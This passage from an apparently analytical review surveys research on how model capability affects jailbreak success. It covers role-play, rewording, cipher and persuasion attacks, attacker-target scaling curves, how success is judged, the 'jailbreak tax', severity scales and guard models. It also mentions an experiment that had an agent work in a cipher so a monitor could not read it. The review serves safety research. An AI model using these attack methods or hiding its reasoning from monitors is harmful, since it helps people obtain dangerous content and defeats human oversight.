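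Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping more of the moral content changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusals levelled off at about what a single harm direction could produce. If other models work this way, pretraining could improve a model's understanding of harm without much effect on when it refuses. But the full test covered only OLMo-3, and in a smaller comparison, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals depended on moral content more broadly.

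### Signals that models don't act on

*Readable Before Actionable* studies a close parallel to recognising harm, which is whether a model can tell embedded instructions from data. A probe on Qwen2.5 7B distinguished them even when the researchers reversed the formatting cues between training and testing, scoring 0.924 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The researchers then swapped only this signal between pairs of prompts that called for different tools. In the 7B model's first 16 layers, the swap never changed which tool the model chose, although a probe could already detect the signal there. Between layers 18 and 22, the swap changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases. "Before" in the title refers to the signal being detectable in earlier layers than those where it affects the choice.

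The signal mattered much less in simulated attacks on agents. Weakening it lowered the attack success rate only from 34.6% to 33.8%. Weakening a different direction, found by comparing hijacked runs with runs where the agent resisted, cut the rate to 21.2%. The model could distinguish instructions from data, but this apparently didn't determine whether an attack succeeded.

A scan of six models in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Among Qwen2.5 models, attack success rose from 32.1% at 0.5B to 47.0% at 7B, with no clear change at 14B, though the 0.5B model often failed even ordinary tasks. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B was only 27.1%. Yet in all six models, a probe could separate instructions from data perfectly within the first third of the layers, though this test was easier than the one with reversed formatting. Since the information was available in every model, its availability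 can't explain why attack success differed.

Refusals of harmful requests can fail in a similar way. *SafeDepth* (2026) describes cases in which a probe detected harmful intent midway through a model, but changing a later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer. Sun, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Semantic Cloaking for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, found that breaking up the sensitive content of a request can weaken refusal even when the model can still infer the meaning. The model could be recognising the harm but failing to refuse, or it could be failing to recognise the harm because it may not have inferred the meaning by the time it starts to answer.

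### Which step fails

Earlier studies differ on what a successful jailbreak does inside a model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the models it tested, which suggests that those models failed to recognise the harm. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, which suggests that the models recognised the harm but failed to act on it.

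Both can be right because attacks differ. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B and reported similar patterns in Qwen2.5 7B.

| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording by another model | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
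| Request hidden in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

In role-play, the model recognises the harm but fails to act on it, while the other two attacks begin with a failure to recognise it. The rewording result is puzzling, since the model answered even though its refusal signal was active. The code attack is the most relevant to the pessimists' argument because it depends on a skill. The model could follow the code well enough to give a harmful answer, but it recognised the harm only after it had started writing that answer. If encoding the answer also weakens this later recognition, that might help explain why GPT-4 was more vulnerable in 2023 when both the request and the answer were in Base64 than when only the request was.

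Known failures therefore include both failures to recognise harm and failures to act on that recognition. Failures to act seem common in the more capable models, which often answer requests they have labelled harmful. The results for disguised requests are harder to classify, because most tests don't measure whether a model that understood a request also judged it harmful.

As models improve, they should miss harm less often, at least when it is apparent from the text. Mismatched generalization could still let a new way of disguising harmful requests work for a time. Greater ability alone is less likely to help when a model recognises harm but fails to act on it.

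However, training can strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing it. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned both models so that the harm and refusal signals would rise together, in the prompt and during the answer. Average attack success fell to about a fifth of its original level, and the models didn't refuse more harmless requests. If this works on much larger models, developers could train models that recognise harm better to refuse it more often, without collecting examples of every disguise.

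## Statistical comparisons across many models

Most experiments so far compare a few models at a time. Other studies test dozens and look for a statistical relationship between ability and attack success. These larger studies can show whether a pattern holds widely, but not what causes it.

### More than 600 pairings

Panfilov and colleagues had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings. The targets were 22 open models and seven commercial ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The attackers were open models with their refusals removed.

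They used four attack methods, all in ordinary language. Two repeatedly revise a prompt based on the target's replies, one builds up to the request over a conversation, and one uses a list of persuasion techniques. For each pairing, they took the first 50 requests in HarmBench, allowed up to 25 attempts at each, and kept the best method's result.

More capable models were better attackers. Their average success rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro scores, with a rank correlation above 0.84. The link was strongest for scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect that good attackers are good at persuasion. Instruction following probably also helped, because attackers had to write their prompts in a fixed format and each failure to do so counted as a failed attempt.

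More capable models were also harder targets. The highest success rate against a target fell gradually as the target's MMLU-Pro score approached the best attacker's, about 62%, and then steeply. Excluding four early Llama models, which were far more robust than the rest, a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve explained 83% of the variation between targets. Repeating one attack with a set of requests about catastrophic risks produced higher success rates but similar trends.

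### The fitted curve

Panfilov and colleagues then modelled success as a function of the gap in ability between attacker and target:

success = sigmoid(1.73 × gap − 0.79)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The gap is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the target's, after converting each score p to the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)). This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 96% is about as large as a rise from 38% to 62%.

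| Gap | Example | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Attacker scores 62%, target 38% | 0.72 |
| 0 | Both score 62% | 0.31 |
| −1 | Attacker scores 62%, target 82% | 0.07 |

The researchers used this curve to forecast how often human attackers will succeed, assuming that a person scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. Such a person would succeed 31% of the time against a model with the same score and about 7% of the time against one that scores 96%. The forecast treats MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, as a measure of jailbreaking skill. It also assumes that people will keep using methods like the four in the study. The researchers acknowledge that people can learn from one successful attack and reuse it on other requests.

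The percentages are also shaky because the paper's separate fits for each of 27 targets don't match the combined curve. Without the four unusual Llama models, only four of the remaining 23 intercepts are negative, and the median is +1.23, compared with −0.79 for the combined curve. That would put success between equals at 77%, not 31%.

### When only the target improves

Each separate fit holds the target fixed and varies the attacker, so its slope shows how much a better attacker helps. The forecast, however, assumes that an improvement in the target hurts the attacker as much as an equal loss of the attacker's ability. That holds only if all targets have the same intercept, but the intercepts differ. In the Qwen2.5 family, the intercept rises from 1.31 for the 0.5B model to 2.83 for the 72B model, which offsets some of the larger model's advantage.

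The table below shows estimates, based on the separate fits, of how well two attackers would do against targets of different sizes. One attacker scores 25% on MMLU-Pro, about the same as the older model Vicuna 13B, and the other scores 62%, the same as the best attacker in the study.

| Target | Target's MMLU-Pro score | Success of the 25% attacker | Success of the 62% attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
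| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45% | 70% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 63% | 37% | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17% | 29% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 18% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59% | 29% | 85% |

Against Qwen2.5, the weaker attacker does much worse as the target grows, while the stronger one gets nearly every request answered at any size. Neither attacker does steadily worse against larger Llama models. So the results on open models only partly support the claim that a more capable target is harder to jailbreak.

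The steep fall in success comes from the seven commercial models, the only targets clearly more capable than every attacker. Their developers had also trained them differently from the open models, and may have added filters that outsiders can't see. The capability scores may not be comparable either, because the researchers tested the open models themselves, without letting them reason before answering, but took the commercial models' scores from a testing company or the developers. If those tests allowed reasoning, the scores would overstate the commercial models' lead.

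Still, a curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets closely matched the results for reasoning models from OpenAI and Google, which would be unlikely if ability were unrelated to attack success. The match is weaker for individual models, since even curves fitted separately to o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro explain only 29% to 47% of the variation in attack success.

### How much safety training can change

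The four Llama models that broke the trend were the three sizes of Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B. The combined curve predicts that the best attacker would succeed about 91% of the time against Llama 2 7B, but the fit for that model alone gives about 12%. Panfilov and colleagues note that Llama 2 was known for refusing some harmless requests and that Llama 3 8B seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models returned to the general trend, so Meta's newer and more capable models were easier to jailbreak than its older ones.

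*HarmBench* shows the effect of safety training more directly, because its researchers trained a model. They adversarially trained Mistral 7B against GCG, updating the attack strings to keep them effective. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% against Llama 2 13B, a larger model that was already among the most robust. The training gave weaker protection against attacks that differ from GCG, including two that Panfilov and colleagues used. It also made the model somewhat less capable. The model scored 6.0 on a test of conversation and knowledge, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model.

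*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2026 review by Xu, Hu and colleagues, allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap between old and new models comes from safety training. The researchers ran 13 attacks on ten models. To check whether newer models looked robust because their developers had trained them on HarmBench, they fine-tuned two older 7B models, from Qwen and Mistral, on HarmBench and compared them with o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also wrote new requests that overlapped little with HarmBench.

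| Models | Average success on HarmBench | Average success on new requests |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, original | 60% | 59% |
| Older models, fine-tuned on HarmBench | 32% | 33% |
| o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 23% |

Xu and colleagues emphasize that the newer models remained more robust, so exposure to the benchmark can't fully explain their advantage. But the fine-tuning closed about 70% of the gap on both sets of requests without making the older models any more capable. Some of that improvement may be indiscriminate refusal. Even so, a difference this large between an old model and a new one could come mostly from safety training.

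### What the IFEval scores show

Panfilov and colleagues also measured IFEval, but used MMLU-Pro for their curve. Their tables allow a rough check of whether models that follow instructions better are easier to jailbreak. The figures below are rank correlations between 18 open targets' benchmark scores and the success rates predicted by the separate fits, leaving out the four unusual Llama models. A negative number means higher-scoring models tend to be harder to jailbreak.

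| Benchmark | Against the 25% attacker | Against the 62% attacker |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −0.39 | −0.12 |
| MMLU-Pro | −0.49 | −0.18 |

These results give no sign that better instruction following makes a model easier to jailbreak with these attacks. If anything, the models that followed instructions better were slightly safer, but with 18 models neither IFEval figure is clearly different from zero. Scores on the two benchmarks also rise together, so the data can't separate the effect of instruction following from that of general capability.

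The study's design may have favoured models that follow instructions well. The researchers gave every target model the system prompt written for Llama 2, which includes an instruction to be safe, so that all of them would usually refuse plain harmful requests. A model that follows instructions reliably should keep to that prompt better, so the result might have been different without it.

### Comparisons that found no trend, or the opposite one

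*HarmBench* found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families, which is hard to reconcile with the curve. Larger models in a family usually score higher on MMLU-Pro, so they should have been harder to jailbreak. One possible explanation is that most of the models it compared were no more capable than good attackers, a range where the curve is fairly flat. Another is that ability matters little when developers, data and training methods are roughly constant. The fits for the newer Llama models also suggest this.

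*Safetywashing* found a weak trend in the opposite direction. It applied principal component analysis to the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks to find the single score that best captures the differences between the models. This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation. The paper then calculated the rank correlation between this score and resistance to attack.

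| Test of resistance | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts written by people | −0.31 |
| TAP, in which a model writes and refines the prompts | −0.43 |
| GCG | −0.28 |
| ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult language questions | +0.82 |

Higher scores mean more resistance, so the negative correlations indicate that more capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues cite this study as agreeing with their own result, but they appear to have misread the sign. With 26 models, only the TAP correlation is large enough to be unlikely by chance.

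The mix of models could easily produce such a correlation, and a different selection might have reversed it. Two Mixtral models, from a developer whose early models had little safety training, were among the four most capable, while the robust Llama 2 models were in the middle or lower half. Unlike the larger study, this one reused prompts prepared in advance instead of letting an attacker adapt to each target.

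ANLI questions are meant to cause wrong answers, not to get past refusals, so more capable models do better on them. *Safetywashing* also found a moderate positive correlation between capability and strict instruction following, and the more capable models in the same collection tended to resist jailbreaks slightly less well. This is what the pessimists would expect, but two weak or moderate correlations with capability don't establish that instruction following and jailbreaks are connected.

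### How well attacks transfer

An attacker often prepares a prompt on one model and uses it on another. Xu and colleagues measured this by creating prompts on four source models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and trying them on three others of 3 to 27 billion parameters. They report how often the prompts worked on the new models, and also a transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = success on the new model ÷ success on the source model

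| Attack | Average success after transfer | Average transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive, which optimizes a prompt using the model's word probabilities | 43.4% | 0.46 |
| PAP, which uses persuasion | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| PAIR, in which a model revises its prompts | 28.4% | 1.34 |
| DrAttack, which splits up the request | 11.4% | 2.62 |
| CipherChat | 3.7% | 0.14 |

A ratio above 1 means that prompts worked better on the new models than on the source models they were made for. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the source model is more capable or has better safety training. A prompt that nearly works on a well-defended model may easily work on a weaker one. The optimists would predict this, but it doesn't show whether the difference comes from capability or safety training. The ratios can also mislead when an attack rarely works on its source model. DrAttack succeeded on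 only 2.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a 10% success rate elsewhere would give a ratio of 4.

CipherChat's prompts transferred worst of the 13 attacks. Unlike persuasion prompts, they work only if the new model can use the cipher, and all three new models were fairly small. A transfer test is therefore likely to favour attacks in plain language and to understate the danger of coded requests to a model that can read them.

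### Why coded requests can behave differently

The four methods in the study by Panfilov and colleagues produce prompts that almost any chat model can understand, so greater ability can hardly raise the first factor in the three-factor formula, though it can when a request is written in a cipher. These attacks can therefore succeed less often against more capable models even if coded requests succeed more often.

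Xu and colleagues' results show both patterns. The table gives attack success rates for five of their ten models. GPTFuzzer produces plain-language variations on ready-made jailbreak prompts.

| Model | GPTFuzzer | CipherChat | Average of 13 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.5% | 9.5% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.0% | 68.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0% | 42.5% | 23.2% |
| o1-mini | 9.0% | 0.5% | 16.8% |
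| Qwen3 235B | 56.0% | 50.0% | 61.8% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo against GPTFuzzer, a plain-language attack, but far less safe against CipherChat, which uses a cipher. A study using only GPTFuzzer would therefore suggest that stronger models are harder to jailbreak, and one using only CipherChat would suggest the opposite. Ability doesn't explain all the results, however, because o1-mini resisted both attacks and Mistral 7B was the most vulnerable of the ten models to CipherChat. That is odd for a small model if the attack requires decoding, so CipherChat's harmful examples may explain most of Mistral 7B's vulnerability. The Mistral 7B result is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 47% for the same model and attack.

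The averages don't show a simple trend either. Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3, both large and capable models, were about as easy to jailbreak as Mistral 7B. Xu and colleagues conclude that neither scale nor stronger reasoning guarantees safety. The ranking of developers can also change with the type of attack. In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek models partly resisted prompts produced by automated search but were more vulnerable than GPT-4 Turbo to prompts written by people.

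A scaling curve therefore describes only the attacks used to produce it. Panfilov and colleagues found that even among their four plain-language methods, a stronger method let weaker attackers succeed against more capable targets. A method that exploits a skill the target has newly acquired could change the curve's direction as well as its position, because the gap in general ability would no longer limit the attacker. For example, someone who copies a working cipher prompt doesn't need to be more capable than the target or even understand why the prompt works.

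## What a successful jailbreak yields, and how success is scored

Every attack success rate depends on the judge that decides which replies count as harmful, and changing the judge can affect the rate more than changing the model. In the October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues, the low-resource-language attack had a success rate of 96.0%, pooled over three small open models, when scored by keyword matching, which counts any reply without a common refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 2.7% when scored by a stricter evaluator, the language model Qwen3-30B with written scoring instructions. Of the study's eight attacks, this one ranked first by keyword matching and last by the stricter evaluator.

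### Why judges disagree

The Qwen3 evaluator first decides whether the reply is a refusal, which scores zero. It rates any other reply from 1 to 5 for how specific it is (s) and how convincing it is (c), then combines the ratings:

score = (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

A reply counts as a success only if it scores above 0.5. A reply with a middling 3 on both ratings scores exactly 0.5 and fails, so a vague answer isn't enough.

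The researchers also read 50 replies from one model, Vicuna. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, apparently treating translation as the task. These replies neither refused nor helped, so at most 38% of the replies they read could have been real successes, although keyword matching gave the attack 100% on this model. The stricter evaluator gave 6%, which could be too low because nobody had checked that evaluator against human labels in this setting.

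Keyword matching can count jailbreaks even when there was no attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, in plain English. Every request drew at least one reply without a refusal phrase, so keyword matching gave a success rate of 100%. Some of these replies were incoherent text containing words from the request. The stricter evaluator found a success for 50% of the requests, and an informal reading by hand found one for about 42%, which is still high for a model that nearly always refuses on the first attempt.

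### Checking judges against people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) ran six automated evaluators on two sets of replies that people had already labelled. The first set has 400 replies, including refusals. The second has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, excluding refusals, and people judged only 73 of them to be successful jailbreaks.

An evaluator called JADES agreed with people most often, on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. It splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each one. StrongREJECT, whose scoring instructions the Qwen3 evaluator used, came second with 89.5% and 93.0%. Two evaluators that rely mainly on a language model's overall verdict did noticeably worse.

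These percentages overstate how good an evaluator is when few attacks succeed. On the second set, an evaluator that labeled every reply a failure would have been right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench evaluator, one of the two weaker ones, was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the replies it labeled successful really were. Mu's figures imply about 30 false alarms and 18 missed jailbreaks. Because these errors partly cancelled out, the evaluator would have reported a success rate of about 26%, close to the true 22%. The errors might not cancel on a model that fails in different ways, so an evaluator that gets the overall success rate right for one model can still give a misleading comparison between two models.

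Each of the two sets came from researchers who had also built one of the six evaluators, which could have helped JADES on the first set. But JADES also did best on the second set, which came from the makers of a rival evaluator. All the replies were in English and came from models that are now old. The human labels for the first set were also fairly lenient, since Mu counted partial successes as successes.

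### Telling inability from refusal

Lenient judging could distort the comparison between weak and strong models, because weak models probably produce more replies that neither refuse nor help. Nguyen and colleagues' results don't show this directly. The choice of evaluator changed the ranking of the attacks, but Vicuna had the highest overall attack success rate under all three evaluators.

The table shows how the distortion could arise, using the invented weak, middling and strong models that illustrated the three-factor formula. It assumes that a model that misunderstands a request always writes an irrelevant reply with no refusal phrase.

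| Invented model | Refuses | Misunderstands | Complies uselessly | Answers usefully | Success by keyword matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5% | 95.0% | 3.2% | 1.4% | 99.5% |
| Middling | 40.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 24.0% | 60.0% |
| Strong | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 6.9% |

As models become more able, the share of useful answers they give to jailbreak prompts rises and then falls, but keyword matching makes them seem steadily safer. A study that used keyword matching would therefore support the view that more able models are safer, even if a model of middling ability was by far the most dangerous.

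A strict judge would detect the rise and fall in jailbreak success. But if it counted both gibberish and refusals simply as failures, its scores would not show that weak models look safe because they produce gibberish, while strong models look safe because they refuse.

Sorting failures by type avoids this problem. In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) divide replies into refusals, irrelevant replies, unhelpful ones, incorrect ones and successes. They tested five attacks on four models. One attack, PAIR, mostly led to refusals, while another, ReNeLLM, mostly led to replies too superficial to help. More capable models might give better answers to ReNeLLM, but wouldn't necessarily refuse PAIR less often.

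Liu and colleagues also checked replies by hand and found that widely used evaluators built on GPT-4 overstated attack success by 27% on average. In one case, the attacker asked about physical assault and got a harmful reply about attacks on the internet instead. Their own evaluator compares each reply with a reference that lists what a full answer would contain. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to produce the references, so the method may be less reliable for answers from models with much more knowledge.

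Better evaluators may avoid much of the bias against weak models. In Mu's tests, JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed replies as successes in the set with refusals and 3.9% in the set without them. If JADES tended to mistake replies that merely looked compliant for successes, its error rate should have been higher in the set without refusals.

### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model's answer can be harmful and on topic but still worse than the model could have given. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024), which introduced the StrongREJECT evaluator, drew attention to this problem. According to Zhu and colleagues, it found that many published attacks produced replies that complied in form but were worse than the model's answers to ordinary requests.

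In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić and colleagues named this loss and defined it as the relative drop in performance from an unaligned model to a jailbroken one. They tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using mathematics and biology questions. The tax was close to zero for many-shot jailbreaking but above 90% for PAIR and TAP, probably because these two attacks keep rewording the request. Rewording can change the question, so the model may give a good answer to something the attacker didn't ask. Panfilov and colleagues relied partly on attacks of this kind, so some of the successes in their 600 pairings may have been of little use to an attacker.

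Neither study showed whether the tax would remain as high for the strongest models. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and tested Opus 4.6 a second time with maximum thinking. Of their 28 jailbreaks, 19 use a cipher, and the rest use methods such as role-play, injected instructions or optimized strings of text. Most of the 28 came from experienced testers who had been trying to get past Anthropic's safeguards, rather than from academic papers.

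The researchers tested each jailbreak on the multiple-choice questions in five benchmarks. GPQA Diamond asks graduate-level science questions, and the others cover biological knowledge, virology, laboratory protocols and how to plan gene cloning. For each jailbreak and benchmark, they tried ten ways of prompting the model for an answer and kept the best result, as a careful attacker would.

They report the loss in two ways:

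absolute loss = accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it

relative loss = absolute loss ÷ accuracy without the jailbreak

The table shows averages across the five benchmarks. The relative loss is the mean of the five relative losses, so it differs slightly from the value calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Accuracy with one | Absolute loss (points) | Relative loss |
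|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

Both measures fall from the weakest model to the strongest. Some of the fall comes from extra thinking rather than a better model, since Opus 4.6 loses about 11% without extra thinking.

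Absolute and relative losses can also rank models differently. On the cloning benchmark, jailbreaks lowered accuracy by 17.9 points for Haiku and 23.8 points for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. Opus, the stronger model, had the larger absolute loss but the smaller relative loss, 25% against 31%, because it started at 97.0% accuracy and Haiku at 57.6%. The remaining accuracy, 73.2% for Opus and 39.7% for Haiku, matters more to an attacker than either loss.

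Guessing hides part of the weak model's loss. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. Haiku's accuracy on this benchmark fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, a relative loss of 39%. Counting only accuracy above 25%, the relative loss was 64%. For Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, the same correction raises the loss only from about 5.5% to 7.6%. The difference in accuracy loss between weak and strong models is therefore probably larger than the published averages suggest.

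### Why stronger models lose less

Much of the difference comes from decoding. Zhu and colleagues examined GPQA transcripts from three of the models and found that decoding success correlated strongly with task performance (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The tax from complex ciphers shrank gradually with model ability, though a few ciphers remained difficult for every model. For jailbreaks without a cipher, the tax had mostly fallen to single digits by Sonnet 4, the second-weakest model. The average loss would probably have been lower if the collection had included fewer ciphers.

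Instruction following also seems to matter. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 most often did best when asked for the answer directly, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with thinking most often did best when told to decode the whole text before reasoning about it. Zhu and colleagues think the weaker models couldn't use the extra directions. This is some of the clearest evidence that an ability close to instruction following increases what a jailbreak yields. But the best method varied a lot, and telling Opus 4.6 to decode first was best in only about a third of cases.

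Jailbreaks lowered scores more on questions that require reasoning. To estimate how much each benchmark depends on reasoning, the researchers compared jailbreak-free scores with and without reasoning. Reasoning added about 25 points on GPQA but only 1 point on the test of biological knowledge. With jailbreaks, the average relative loss was 21.8% on GPQA and 12.0% on the knowledge test. For each of the three strongest models, scores generally fell more on benchmarks that depended more on reasoning. Haiku showed no clear pattern, perhaps because a model that can't read the question does badly on any kind of question. The link between reasoning and score loss is tentative because there were only five benchmarks.

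Longer jailbreaks also tended to reduce performance more, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the number of tokens a jailbreak added to the prompt and the loss. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a complex jailbreak takes up capacity the model needs for reasoning, but they didn't test this. Huang and colleagues' overload theory is similar, except that the load makes the model miss the harm rather than give a worse answer. *All Code, No Thought* (2025), by Guo, Sleight and Roger, found that models reason poorly in a cipher even when they can translate it accurately. An attacker who needs the model to reason in a cipher may therefore get worse answers than one who only needs it to read the cipher.

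That may explain a much larger loss in a preliminary test with agents. Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals, and let it search the web and hand work to other agents. For the cipher jailbreaks, they told it to keep working in the cipher so that a monitor could not read what it was doing. The model scored 58.6% without a jailbreak, and nine jailbreaks cut that score by an average of 40%. The losses ranged from 1.7% for ROT13 to 75.6% for a jailbreak without a cipher. On ordinary questions, the same model lost between 8% and 15%.

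The 40% figure could be too low or too high. The agent kept to the code in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher, and the loss might have been larger if it had always done so. But the researchers adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and a determined attacker might find versions that cause a smaller loss.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The benchmark questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so a model had no reason to refuse them on their content. The study therefore measures how well a model performs under a jailbreak, not how often the jailbreak gets it to answer a harmful request. Opus 4.6's lower tax doesn't show whether it refuses more or fewer harmful requests than Haiku 4.5. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers.

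Tests with harmless questions also can't show every way a jailbreak might reduce quality. A model that partly recognises the harm in a request may answer vaguely or leave out an important step, which would make the loss larger on real requests. All the models came from one company, though Zhu and colleagues expect the general trend to hold elsewhere. They recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to make a model's help less useful when arguing that the model is safe to release. The evidence is strong enough to support this recommendation, since the strongest model's losses were small, including a loss of only 2% under one automated attack.

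### Fewer successes, better answers

A model can be harder to jailbreak than its predecessor and still do more harm when a jailbreak works. In an example with invented numbers, a task has five steps that succeed or fail independently, and the instructions are useful only if all five are right.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the jailbroken request | 40% | 10% |
| Gets each step right | 60% | 90% |
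| Gets all five steps right | 8% | 59% |
| Gives working instructions, per attempt | 3.1% | 5.9% |

An attacker's chance of getting working instructions from one attempt is nearly twice as high with the newer model, even though its measured attack success rate would be three quarters lower if the judge counted any detailed answer as harmful. The newer model would be safer than the older one only if it answered less than about 5% of the time.

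Retrying makes the comparison worse for the newer model. If attempts are independent, an attacker who keeps going until the model answers needs 2.5 attempts on average with the older model and 10 with the newer one. That is little extra effort for an answer that works 59% of the time instead of 8%. The higher reliability matters even more to an attacker without the expertise to tell a good answer from a bad one.

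If jailbreaks had reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking by a third, as they did Haiku's, it would still have answered about 56% of the benchmark questions correctly, compared with Haiku's 41%. Its actual loss was smaller, and the jailbroken Opus outscored an unaltered Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks.

Unlike the task in this example, an insulting message or a simple scam email doesn't need five correct steps, and a weak model may write one well enough. For requests like these, a lower success rate means less harm. The yield matters most for difficult tasks, such as work on weapons or advanced hacking, where a weak model's help would be of little use.

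### Rating severity

An attack success rate gives little idea of how serious a particular jailbreak is, and developers have started looking for a better measure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who discover a jailbreak have no safe and reliable way to tell the company. A shared severity scale would at least help researchers and companies discuss how urgent a reported jailbreak is.

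The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a framework for grading jailbreaks in November 2026. It rates each jailbreak by the capabilities it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). The framework resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

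A similar draft from Anthropic shows how such a rating might work in practice. The company released it at the start of July 2026 as a way for developers and governments to discuss risk in the same terms, as reported by Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. It covers only cybersecurity and has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. Four scores add up to the level:

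- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different targets or tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique

None of the four scores is a success rate, although an unreliable technique would lose points on effort. Wrong answers lower the first score if an expert has to sort the useful outputs from the useless ones, because the jailbreak hasn't replaced the expert.

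A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new gets 0 on the first score, which alone makes its overall rating 0, however well it works. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have rated highly, but it would rate 0 today because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell.

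This rating depends heavily on the model's ability. A role-play prompt that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo 97% of the time would probably rate 0 now, since that model can do little that free tools can't. A technique that works only occasionally on a leading model could rate much higher. As open models improve, though, a given answer becomes less of a gain over what people can get without a jailbreak.

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include that a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. Attacks that depend on decoding or on following long instructions could qualify, because developers can't simply remove such useful skills.

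## Tests of parity between guard models and the models they guard

Developers can leave a useful skill such as decoding in a model and screen the model with a guard. External parity requires the guard to be as capable as the model it screens. External parity is easier to test than parity inside a single model, because researchers can choose a guard of known ability, keep the screened model and the attack the same, and count how many attempts the guard blocks.

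### One target, three guards

Huang and colleagues ran this test with the codes they taught during a conversation. The target was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the guards were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The guards had no special training, only a prompt telling them to look for unsafe content. Each guard checked the input and the output, and saw the whole conversation, including the lesson in the code. The attacker had six attempts at each HarmBench request. The researchers also sent 100 clearly harmless encoded requests, once each, to measure false alarms.

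| Guard | Attack success | Harmless coded requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | about 65% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | near zero | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 64% | 0% |

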